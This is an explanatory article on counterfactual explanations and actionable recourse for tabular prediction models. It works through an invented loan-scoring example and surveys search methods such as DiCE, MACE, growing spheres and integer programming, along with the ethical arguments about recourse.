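# Counterfactual explanations and actionable recourse for models of tabular data

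## What counterfactual explanations and recourse are

Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview, or who counts as high risk. Many of these models work on tabular data, which has one row per person and one column per feature, such as income or blood pressure. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of one person's row for which the model gives the prediction that person wanted. Recourse is the person's ability to obtain that prediction through changes they can make. Researchers usually look for recourse by computing counterfactuals, but a person can have many counterfactuals and still lack recourse if they all require changes the person can't make.

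The current use of the term "counterfactual explanation" goes back to a law review article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and her coauthors wanted a kind of explanation that a company could give without revealing the internal workings of its model. In their example, a lender turns down someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

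The person's row, x, is a list of feature values. The model turns x into a score f(x), and the lender approves the application if the score is at least some threshold t. For someone the lender has refused, f(x) is below t, and a counterfactual explanation is another row x′ with f(x′) ≥ t. There are usually many such rows. Wachter and colleagues thought the ideal one changes x as little as possible, but that several different ones would often help a person more than the closest one alone.

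### A loan model small enough to do by hand

Take a lender with this (invented) scoring rule:

score = monthly income in $1,000s − 4 × credit utilisation − 0.5 × number of open loans

Credit utilisation is the share of a person's credit limit currently in use, from 0 to 1. The lender approves applicants who score 0 or more. An applicant earns $3,000 a month, uses 90% of her credit limit and has two open loans, so her score is 3 − 3.6 − 1 = −1.6, and the lender rejects her. Here are three ways to raise her score to 0.

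| | Income ($1,000s a month) | Utilisation | Open loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 3.0 | 0.90 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Lower utilisation | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Higher income | 4.6 | 0.90 | 2 | 0 |
| No loans, slightly lower utilisation | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last three rows is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. Changes can also be combined. For example, a raise of $600 a month with utilisation at 0.65 also gives exactly 0. Closing both loans without any other change is not enough, because it only brings her to −0.6. The formula gives no reason to prefer one successful route over another, so whoever writes the letter to the applicant has to choose.

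### Three claims that sound like one

Suppose the letter says, "If your credit utilisation had been 50%, we would have approved you." An applicant could reasonably take that to mean any of the following.

1. The model's output would change, i.e. f(x′) ≥ t.
2. She can make the change, i.e. x′ lies in her reachable set, the inputs she could arrive at from where she is now.
3. Her real outcome would improve, i.e. she would be more likely to repay the loan, and not merely more likely to get it.

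A counterfactual explanation is, by definition, only a claim that the output would change. Wachter and colleagues state that it describes what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality. They give the example of someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. If a lender did this, "had you been born in early January, we would have approved you" would be a correct counterfactual explanation.

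*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model. A person with features x has a set A(x) of feasible actions, and has recourse if at least one action a in that set leads to approval at x + a. Recourse therefore depends on the person and the model, whether or not anyone gives the person an explanation. It is harder to rule out than to find, because ruling it out requires showing that every feasible action fails. A search that returns an impossible change, such as "be ten years younger", does not show this.

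Transparency doesn't guarantee recourse either. The applicant above could know the whole formula and still be unable to reach 0 if her pay is fixed, she has no spare money to put towards her debts, and no lender will raise her card limit or give her new credit.

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, make the same distinction by asking which profile would have led to the loan and which actions would have led to that profile. The first question can be answered from the model alone, but the second also requires knowing what effects the person's actions would have, including how changing one feature would change the others. They reviewed more than fifty published algorithms and found that the vast majority produce profiles. A method with "recourse" in its name may therefore show only that a different profile would change the output.

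An action can flip a model's prediction without improving the real outcome. Suppose the applicant owes $4,500 on cards with a total limit of $5,000. She can bring her utilisation down to 0.5 either by paying off $2,000 or by persuading the card company to raise her limit to $9,000. Both take her score to 0, but only the first reduces her debt. Ustun and colleagues warn that if a person is likely to default, an action that flips the prediction without improving her ability to repay may harm her, because she ends up with a loan she can't pay back. They suggest starting from a flipset, their term for a list of alternative changes that would each flip the prediction, and keeping only those likely to improve repayment as well. This requires causal evidence that the scoring model does not contain.

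Some of the confusion about recourse comes from the word's several meanings. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) find that "recourse" is used for the input variables that need to change, the actions the person must take, and the actions that would change the real-world target. They add that none of these is the word's ordinary meaning, which is closer to lodging an objection.

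### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand why a decision about them was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what could change to get a better result in future. They hoped counterfactuals would serve all three aims.

Counterfactual explanations are perhaps simplest to use when contesting a decision. If the applicant paid her cards down to 50% last month, a letter about utilisation shows her that the lender used an old figure and would have approved her on the correct one. Without that explanation, she might have to check everything the lender holds on her. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, call this appeal, and distinguish it from recourse in the narrow sense, where the record is right and the person's situation has to change. They propose that the notice cover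 both, by telling people which office to contact if the profile it describes already fits them, and how long they have to make the changes if it doesn't.

A counterfactual can also reveal that a model depends on a feature that should not matter. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students did not change race. This is evidence that the network's predictions for the Black students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because other counterfactuals that were not shown may change it.

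A counterfactual that helps someone understand a decision may not help them change the next one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. One true counterfactual is that someone five to ten years younger would have got the loan. Another is that the applicant would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. The first gives the main reason for the rejection but can't be acted on, while the second can be acted on but hides the main reason. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a worse case, where an explanation that picks out whatever is easiest to change may conceal that the decision hinged on race and leave the person believing that they controlled the outcome.

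Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse is a recommendation problem, not an explanation problem. That seems right for any method that selects counterfactuals by how easy they are to act on. One remedy is to show several, so that the 65-year-old sees both the counterfactual that changes age and the one that changes debt. But each extra counterfactual reveals a little more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms worried about trade secrets will provide many.

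Feature attribution is the more usual tool for learning which features counted most. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one person and reports its weights, and SHAP, which divides the gap between a person's score and the average score among the features. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns $4,000 a month, uses 40% of her credit and has one loan, for a score of 1.9. The refused applicant scores 3.5 points less, and SHAP (treating the features as independent) would attribute 2 of those points to utilisation, 1 to income and 0.5 to loans. She can see from this what counted most against her, but not that 50% utilisation would be enough. When a model is curved, local weights can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues drew a curve in one variable and fitted straight lines to it around a single point, over narrower and wider ranges, and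 found that some lines sloped up and others down. One line predicted a score of −10 at a value where the true score was 91.5. They grant that the two kinds of method are not really rivals, since a counterfactual wouldn't help a person who wanted to know the local slope.

### Why recourse might be worth having

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is a fundamental good for anyone living among algorithms and bureaucracies. They start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step is a means to the next. Someone wants a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to look after a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too. Their evidence includes a New Jersey study of people whose driving licences the state had suspended, in which 42% lost their jobs and 45% of those could not find another.

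They then borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that some goods are "modally robust", meaning that they deliver a benefit across a range of ways things might go, not just as things are. Friendship is one example, since a friend would still take your side if it became inconvenient. On this account, recourse is the assurance that if an institution decides against you, you will have some way to get the decision reversed and can find out what it is. That assurance gives people reason to plan and to trust the system they are planning around. A second argument for recourse, from Kant, is that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and people can only do that under rules they can understand and respond to.

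Strictly speaking, this makes recourse valuable for the planning and trust it secures. It also requires much more than a list of changes for one model. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails on the job market and asks what to do differently. Research universities advise publishing more, while small teaching colleges advise giving up publishing to teach. Each piece of advice may be sound, but following one means giving up on the other.

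They expect some readers to object that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes one refusal so damaging, and that it is one more chore for people with the least time and money. They reply that we can work on both recourse and insecurity, and that recourse already exists but is badly distributed. Wealthy people, for example, pay a lawyer to get them out of a parking ticket. The point about distribution is the stronger one because it gives a reason to care about recourse even in a society that is also trying to reduce insecurity, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection that recourse is a chore.

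Sullivan and Kasirzadeh raise the related objection that recourse moves responsibility from the institution to the person it turned away. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials, against regulations. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed a few fountain walls. This is true, and the tenants could do it next time, but it is absurd as an explanation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh infer that prioritizing recourse assumes the model is fair to begin with. The example counts against giving advice instead of an explanation but not against giving both, although a lender with room for only one sentence will have to choose.

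### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that must hold for this kind of advice to be useful. They consider both counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give.

- A change in a feature corresponds to some clear action. "Raise your income to $4,600" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing jobs. If the model also counted years with the current employer, changing jobs would raise one feature and reset the other.
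- The spread of values in the training data is enough to put different features on one scale. Some such scale is necessary before anyone can call a 40-point drop in utilisation a smaller change than $1,600 a month. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of annual income, and a competitor's with $10,000, and neither figure has anything to do with what the change would take out of this applicant.
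- Nothing outside the decision matters. A person who is about to move to a job with better health insurance shouldn't stay put for the sake of a credit score.
- The model is stable, monotonic and binary. Stable means that the same formula will be in use when she reapplies. Monotonic means that movement in the recommended direction never hurts, so that getting halfway, or overshooting, does no damage. The loan formula above has this property, but a model could prefer people with two to four years in their job to people with five or more. Binary means that the only question is yes or no, whereas real lenders also set an interest rate, and the advice may lead her to a loan at a rate she would never accept.

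A lender could try to tailor its advice by learning about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the advice is meant to give her back some control over her life, but to get it right the lender has to pry into her life and decide for her what would be good. Lawyers and doctors do much the same, but they have a duty to act in her interest and the lender does not.

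## Searching for the closest input with a different prediction

The applicant with a score of −1.6 could reach 0 through many combinations of changes to income, utilisation and loans, and a search method must select one or a few. Most methods define a distance between rows of data and find the row nearest to hers that the lender would approve. The distance formula, which the applicant never sees, therefore strongly affects which changes she is advised to make.

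### Wachter's method

Training a model normally means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's row until the prediction reaches a target y′. The quantity they minimise, known as the loss, is

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the prediction misses the target, and the second is large when the new row is far from the old one. λ sets how much a miss counts relative to distance. The search goes like this:

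1. Start from a random x′.
2. Work out how the loss responds to a small change in each feature, move x′ slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until it stops falling. This is gradient descent.
3. If f(x′) is still too far from y′, raise λ and go back to step 2.
4. Do all of this again from other random starts and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck at a point that beats its neighbours but isn't the closest overall.

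For d, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

A feature's MAD is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median value. A change therefore counts as small if people in the data already differ by about that much. A few enormous incomes barely affect the MAD but would inflate a standard deviation.

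Suppose the lender's data have a MAD of 1 for income (in thousands of dollars a month), 0.2 for utilisation and 1 for open loans. The table gives the distance to each of the applicant's three counterfactuals, first with these values and then with the MAD for utilisation changed to 0.3.

| | Change | Distance, utilisation MAD 0.2 | Distance, utilisation MAD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | +1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
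| Lower utilisation | −0.4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| No loans, slightly lower utilisation | −2 and −0.15 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

In the first case the lender would tell her to earn more, and in the second to use less of her credit limit. The advice changes only because the lender's other customers vary a bit more in how much credit they use in the second case. Her finances and the scoring rule are the same in both.

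The same example shows what λ does. With the original MADs, raising income adds the most points per unit of distance, so the search changes only income. After a raise of a, in thousands of dollars, the loss is λ(1.6 − a)² + a, which is lowest when the remaining shortfall, 1.6 − a, equals 1/(2λ). At λ = 1 the search stops at an income of $4,100 and a score of −0.5. At λ = 10 it reaches $4,550 and −0.05, and at λ = 100 it reaches $4,595 and −0.005. (If λ is below about 0.31, the loss is lowest with no change.) The score always stays slightly below the threshold, so whoever runs the search has to accept a small shortfall or set the target slightly above the threshold.

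Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the advice shorter. A squared distance spreads the change over many features, and without scaling it can produce impossible values. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give each student in their law school example an average predicted grade. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, the counterfactual gave this student a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. That distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equal changes, although exam scores range far more widely. With the MAD distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The search also gave race, which the data record as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1. Wachter and colleagues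 fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value of race and keeping the closer counterfactual.

The MAD doesn't measure how hard a change is, and it also fails for features where most people have the same value. If more than half of a lender's customers have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is 0 and the formula divides by zero, so someone has to choose a replacement by hand.

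### Several answers at once

Wachter and colleagues suggested running the search from different random starting points and using the results as a varied set of counterfactuals. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, tried this and found that the more counterfactuals they requested, the more were duplicates or failures. When they requested ten on a bail dataset with five features, most were duplicates or failures.

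Their own method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are the average miss and the average distance from the person. The third rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a k-by-k matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). An entry is 1 for two identical counterfactuals and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 when all of them are far from each other. For two counterfactuals a distance s apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + s)².

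DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features, whereas Wachter's distance adds them up. The applicant's higher-income and lower-utilisation rows are then (1.6 + 2)/3 = 1.2 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.79. With the settings Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, this pair gets a distance penalty of 0.30 and a variety bonus of 0.79. Two copies of the higher-income row would get a penalty of 0.27 and no bonus, so offering her both routes scores better under DiCE's objective.

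The main reason to offer several counterfactuals is that whoever runs the search doesn't know what the applicant can do. A single suggestion to change her rent is useless if she can't, and a varied list is more likely to include something she can act on. Several examples might also give her a better idea of where the model's decision changes. Mothilal and colleagues tested this with a rough stand-in for a person, a simple rule that copies the label of the nearest example. Given ten counterfactuals or fewer, the rule matched the model's nearby decisions about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. That is encouraging, but nobody knows whether people generalise from examples in the same way.

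Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared loss with a hinge loss. If the target is a probability of 1, a squared loss keeps favoring further changes to the person's row even after the prediction has switched to approval. The hinge loss drops to zero once the predicted probability passes about 0.73. After the search, they undo the smaller changes one at a time for as long as the prediction holds, so that the advice lists fewer changes.

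The more varied the counterfactuals are, the farther some of them must be from the person. DiCE also needs a model with usable gradients, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find a valid counterfactual. Almost all its counterfactuals were valid in the original tests on four datasets. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports validity of 96% or more on income and credit data, but between 68% and 99% on hospital triage records, depending on the setting. DiCE is still a common starting point for new methods, such as the one in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

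### Searching with nothing but predictions

Someone who can only send a row to a model and get a decision back cannot use gradients. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents growing spheres, a method designed for this situation. It requires the person's row and the ability to request predictions, but no training data.

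The method first scatters random points in a small ball around the person. If any of them gets a different prediction, it halves the radius and tries again until none does. It then scatters points in successive thin shells, moving outwards, until at least one gets a different prediction. It takes the closest such point and simplifies it by resetting the smallest change to the person's original value, then the next smallest, stopping just before the prediction would flip back.

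Laugel and colleagues tried this on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. The final counterfactual changed nine features or fewer for 80% of the test articles, and never more than 17. For one article, about the White House recruiting programmers, only two changes were needed: 2,016 more shares for the least popular article it linked to, and an average of 913 more for the top articles for its keywords.

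The method checks that its result has a different prediction, but the result may not be the closest such point. It can also suggest unnecessary or impossible changes. In the loan example, after scaling by the MADs, the nearest approved point by straight-line distance has an income of about $3,850, a utilisation of 0.76 and 1.6 open loans. This point is on the approval threshold, so resetting any of the three features undoes the approval, and the simplifying step can't remove any changes. The applicant is left with three changes when one would be enough, and it is impossible to have 1.6 open loans. Laugel and colleagues accept that their method can produce unrealistic points, because they aim to explain the classifier, however odd its behaviour. Other methods avoid such points by moving along a graph of real records or by using a generative model.

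### Asking a solver

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) turns the search into a logic problem. Its method, MACE, expresses the model as a logical formula, adds a second formula stating that the new row lies within a distance δ of the person's row, and gives both to a solver. The solver either finds a row that satisfies both formulas or proves that none exists.

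To find the nearest counterfactual, MACE repeats this test with different values of δ. It scales distances to run from 0 to 1 and starts with δ = 0.5. If the solver finds a row, the nearest counterfactual is at most 0.5 away, and MACE tries 0.25. If the solver proves there is no such row, MACE tries 0.75. Each call halves the remaining range, so ten calls determine the distance to within 0.001 and seventeen to within 0.00001. The search produces a counterfactual and a proof that any closer one is closer by at most the remaining range. Given enough time, MACE will find a counterfactual if one exists.

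One can also get several counterfactuals simply by adding a rule against repeating earlier ones and running the solver again. In one example from the paper, a model predicts that a borrower with a latest bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40 will default. The first counterfactual leaves the bill almost unchanged and raises the payment to $1,448. The second has no bill and a payment of $1,241. The third has no bill, a payment of $390 and a graduate degree.

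Calling MACE "model-agnostic" is a little misleading, because it works for many kinds of model but needs access to their internals to translate them into logic. It can also be very slow. Average run times were under half a minute for logistic regression and under two minutes for random forests. For a neural network with just two hidden layers of ten neurons, they ranged from about a minute to more than twelve hours, depending on the dataset, the distance and the precision.

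### Forests of decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above $4,000, and a forest combines the votes of many trees. Lenders and researchers like these models because they predict well on tabular data, but gradient descent can't find counterfactuals for them. Raising income from $3,000 to $3,900 doesn't change the answer to the income question, but adding another $101 does. The slope of the prediction is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change the input.

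In *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) take each tree in the forest that predicts no and list every path in it that ends in a yes. For each path, they change the person's row just enough to follow it, passing each threshold by a small margin. They then run every changed row through the whole forest and, among those it classifies as yes, keep the one closest to the original.

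This method, Feature Tweak, needs the full structure of the trees. It finds the best answer if the forest has only one tree, up to the size of the margin. With more trees, it can miss counterfactuals altogether. Take a (made-up) forest of three trees, each with one question:

- Is income above $4,000?
- Is utilisation 50% or less?
- Does the applicant have at most one open loan?

Three trees vote to reject the loan applicant, who needs two votes for approval. Each change Feature Tweak suggests flips only one tree's vote, so none gets her approved and the method returns her original row. But she would be approved if she earned slightly over $4,000 and closed one loan.

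When Karimi and colleagues compared Feature Tweak with MACE, the original version of Feature Tweak never produced a row with permitted types and ranges of values, so they added a step to repair its suggestions. The repaired version still found nothing for anyone they tried in the census income data, but with a forest it worked for 99% of those they tried in the credit data. Feature Tweak is fast, though, and *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) still uses it, partly because further constraints are easy to add.

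*FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) makes gradient descent usable again by smoothing the trees. It replaces each hard threshold with an S-shaped curve, so that an income of $3,900 counts as nearly passing the $4,000 test and an income of $3,000 as further off. The search uses the slope of the curve to choose its direction. It also keeps checking the original forest, and stops pushing for a different prediction only when that forest's prediction changes.

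A steeper curve follows the real trees more closely but is flatter away from the thresholds, so it gives the search less direction there. A gentler curve gives a clearer direction but follows the trees less closely. The search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. However, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for every person in their tests, and these were closer on average than those from earlier methods for tree ensembles.

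Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, object that searches of this kind can give the same person different advice on different runs. They write the problem as an integer programme, which minimises a quantity subject to constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Integer programming also solves the problem for linear models.

For a forest, the variables record whether the new row goes left or right at each level of each tree. Some constraints make the row follow a single path through each tree. Others keep the paths consistent, so that her income can't be above $4,000 in one tree and below $3,500 in another. A final constraint requires the forest to vote for approval. The solver then searches for the closest row that meets all of these constraints, ruling out whole groups of rows once it can show that none is closer than the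 best found so far. In the three-tree example, with the original MADs, it would return the raise and the closed loan, at a distance of just over 2.

Earlier integer programmes for forests needed a yes-or-no variable for every leaf, the end point of a path through a tree. Parmentier and Vidal's programme needs one for every level, so a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten. Having fewer of these variables makes the method practical, and they report proven optimal answers within seconds for forests of hundreds of trees and data with more than fifty features.

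The guarantee is stronger than Feature Tweak's or FOCUS's, but it requires the complete model, and in the worst case the running time can still become impractically long. It also only guarantees the closest counterfactual under the chosen distance formula. An exact solver's recommendation to the loan applicant would also reverse if the MAD for utilisation went from 0.2 to 0.3. Researchers are still working out which kind of solver is best, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares four of them on ten datasets and adds a new formulation.

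### When the model learns from its prompt

All of these methods assume a fixed, trained model. Some newer systems instead use in-context learning, which makes predictions from examples in a prompt. The user supplies a few dozen labelled rows, such as past applicants and whether they repaid, followed by a new row, and the system predicts its label. Changing the labelled rows changes the decision rule without changing the system's weights.

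Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, define recourse relative to one particular set of labelled rows. They prove that, for a single linear attention layer predicting a linear outcome, the recourse requiring the least effort approaches that of an ordinary linear model when there are enough examples both in training and in the prompt. The systems people would use in practice are far more complicated, but in experiments with such systems, adding more rows reduced the effort recourse required and made it more reliable.

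The search method ASR-ICL only needs to check whether a changed row gets the desired label. It repeatedly picks a few features and tries changes to those, leaving the others alone. If changing a group of features works well, the method becomes more likely to pick those features again. Before testing a change, it corrects anything that breaks a rule about what the person can alter. It used two to three times fewer predictions than a search over all features at once, which matters when each prediction is a call to a large language model.

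With 32 labelled rows in the prompt and TabPFN-2.5, a system built for tables, as the predictor, ASR-ICL found valid recourse for everyone tested on credit, bail and diabetes data. Results with general language models were less consistent. With GPT-4o, the success rate ranged from 99% on the credit data to 71% on the diabetes data. On a student performance task with more than two possible labels, the success rate was 42% to 55% with four smaller open models and 100% with the two systems built for tables.

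Dong and colleagues also compare these results with DiCE and other older methods, and ASR-ICL's advice often appears to have a much lower cost. But they ran the older methods on different, conventionally trained models, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the search. They also repeated their tests with fresh sets of labelled rows and found that average validity and cost barely changed. Because they recomputed the advice for each set, these averages don't show whether the advice an applicant got under one set of rows still works under the next.

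### Asking a language model about itself

Asking a language model what would have changed its answer would be much easier than searching. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. The income data, for example, paired 80 ages with 24 levels of education. They asked each of seven language models for a prediction on every row, so they knew exactly where the nearest counterfactual was. Then they asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it by requesting a prediction for the new row in a fresh conversation.

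When the prompt just asked for a counterfactual, the answers were nearly always valid but changed the input far more than necessary. For houses it had valued below $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This example flips the prediction but shows almost nothing about where the prediction changes.

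When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results under both prompts. Excess distance is how much further than necessary a valid answer was from the original input, as a share of the greatest possible distance. An exact match is a counterfactual as close to the original input as possible.

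| | Excess distance, any counterfactual | Excess distance, smallest change | Exact matches, any counterfactual | Exact matches, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The low excess distances under the second prompt were calculated only from the answers that worked, which were around 40% of o3's answers. No model got an exact match more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

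Mayne and colleagues looked into why the models gave poor counterfactuals. The most likely reason is that the models don't predict their own behaviour. In thirty reasoning transcripts from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. It often wrote as if some other model, which it couldn't inspect, had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers only raised validity from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions don't seem to be the cause, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under all fifty rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic may hold back the weaker models, which picked the closest of four rows only 58% to 72% of the time, but the reasoning models got this right in at least 98% of trials and still gave poor counterfactuals.

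All seven models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven had no clear advantage. The datasets were tiny, which should have made the task easier. Mayne and colleagues collected a prediction for every row, which nobody could do with realistic data, but a lender could still check each suggested change with the model in a fresh prompt before passing it on to an applicant.

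## Rules for allowed changes, and predictions that cannot be changed

Checking a suggested change with the model shows whether it would work, but not whether the applicant could make it. For instance, growing spheres gave her a counterfactual with 1.6 open loans. To rule out such advice, a search needs actionability constraints, which are rules about how features may change. The table gives six common kinds, with examples adapted from *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) and *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).

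| Kind of rule | Example | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The number of dependants stays the same | change = 0 |
| One-directional | A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one | change ≥ 0 |
| Whole-number | Late payments in the past year can only be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12 | new value in {0, 1, …, 12} |
| One-hot encoding | A person owns, rents or has some other housing | own + rent + other = 1 |
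| Logical implication | Someone without a savings account has no savings balance | if account = 0, balance = 0 |
| Linked features | A longer account history means a higher age | change in history ≤ change in age |

A category such as housing is usually given to a model by one-hot encoding, where each possible answer has its own column, with a 1 for the answer that applies and a 0 for the rest. Requiring exactly one of these columns to be 1 stops a search from suggesting that someone both own and rent. Rules for linked features matter because changing one feature can change another in a way that cancels the benefit. If an applicant waits two years for a longer account history, she will also be two years older, which may make the model's prediction less favorable.

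A search can enforce rules one feature at a time if they make a feature immutable, let it change in only one direction, or restrict it to whole numbers. The other three kinds of rule each involve several features, so the search has to consider those features together.

### An integer programme for linear models

Ustun and colleagues turn such rules into a problem that a solver can settle for any linear model. With A(x) as the set of changes that the rules allow, the solver has to

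minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x),

where +1 means approval. To write this as an integer programme, they list the permitted changes to each feature, aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, and work out the cost cⱼₖ of each one in advance. A switch vⱼₖ equals 1 if the solver picks change k for feature j, and uⱼ equals 1 if it leaves the feature alone. The programme then has three main parts:

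- The objective is the total cost, Σ cⱼₖvⱼₖ.
- For each feature, uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1, so the solver picks exactly one change or none.
- The changes must raise the score enough for approval. If wⱼ is the model's weight on feature j, this means Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −Σ wⱼxⱼ, where the sum on the right includes the model's constant term.

Users can add further rules, for example that only one feature in a certain group may change.

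The applicant from the earlier sections has a score of −1.6, so she needs to gain 1.6 points. Suppose she cannot change her pay, can lower her utilisation only from 0.90 to 0.80, and can close both loans. Lowering her utilisation adds at most 0.4 points and closing the loans adds 1, for a total of 1.4. The solver would find that the programme has no solution, which proves that she has no recourse under these rules. If she could lower her utilisation to 0.75, the solver would return that change together with closing both loans.

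The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person in Ustun and colleagues' tests. For continuous features, such as income, the proof holds even if the list of permitted changes is coarse. If each feature can move independently within its range, a linear score is highest when every feature is at one end of its range, so the list only has to include the ends.

The proof depends on where those ends are. If the rules let income rise without limit and the model rewards income, everyone technically has recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that auditors don't conclude that people lack recourse only because a limit was too tight. With loose limits, though, some people will have recourse only through an absurd raise, which an auditor has to spot from its cost.

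### What the programme found in credit data

Ustun and colleagues used the programme to audit three sets of credit models, defining cost as the largest shift in any one feature, measured in percentiles of the population (a choice discussed in the next section). A cost of 0.20 means the person has to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles or more.

The first audit used data on 30,000 credit card customers. The models predicted who would default on an upcoming payment, and differed only in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features in the model. It had little effect on test error, but a large effect on recourse. With a weak penalty, everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, some people lost it, and the median cost for the others rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Ustun and colleagues repeated the audit with different rules and traced the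 lack of recourse to a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults, which a person can eventually clear.

The second audit compared a model trained on 112,500 people with one trained on the same people minus the 14,380 under 35. Young adults often lack the credit history to get loans, so lenders' data tend to underrepresent them. Both models approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A 28-year-old rejected by both models had four routes to approval under the first and one under the second.

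The third audit used German data on 1,000 borrowers and a model that did not include gender. The difficulty of recourse could still differ between men and women with similar predicted risk and the same true outcome. Without gender in the model, men and women whose other features match get the same prediction, but the two groups may differ in those features.

### Checking every point a person can reach

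The integer programme works with a linear model's weights. Ustun and colleagues note that one could apply it to a more complicated model by fitting a straight line near the person, but a failure to find a change would then prove nothing about the real model. Kothari and colleagues instead separate the rules from the model. They first build the person's reachable set,

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)},

and then request the model's prediction for each row in it. There are three possible results:

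- If any row gets approved, the person has recourse.
- If the set is complete and the model turns down every row in it, the person has a fixed prediction.
- If the set is incomplete and the model turns down every row found so far, the method gives no verdict.

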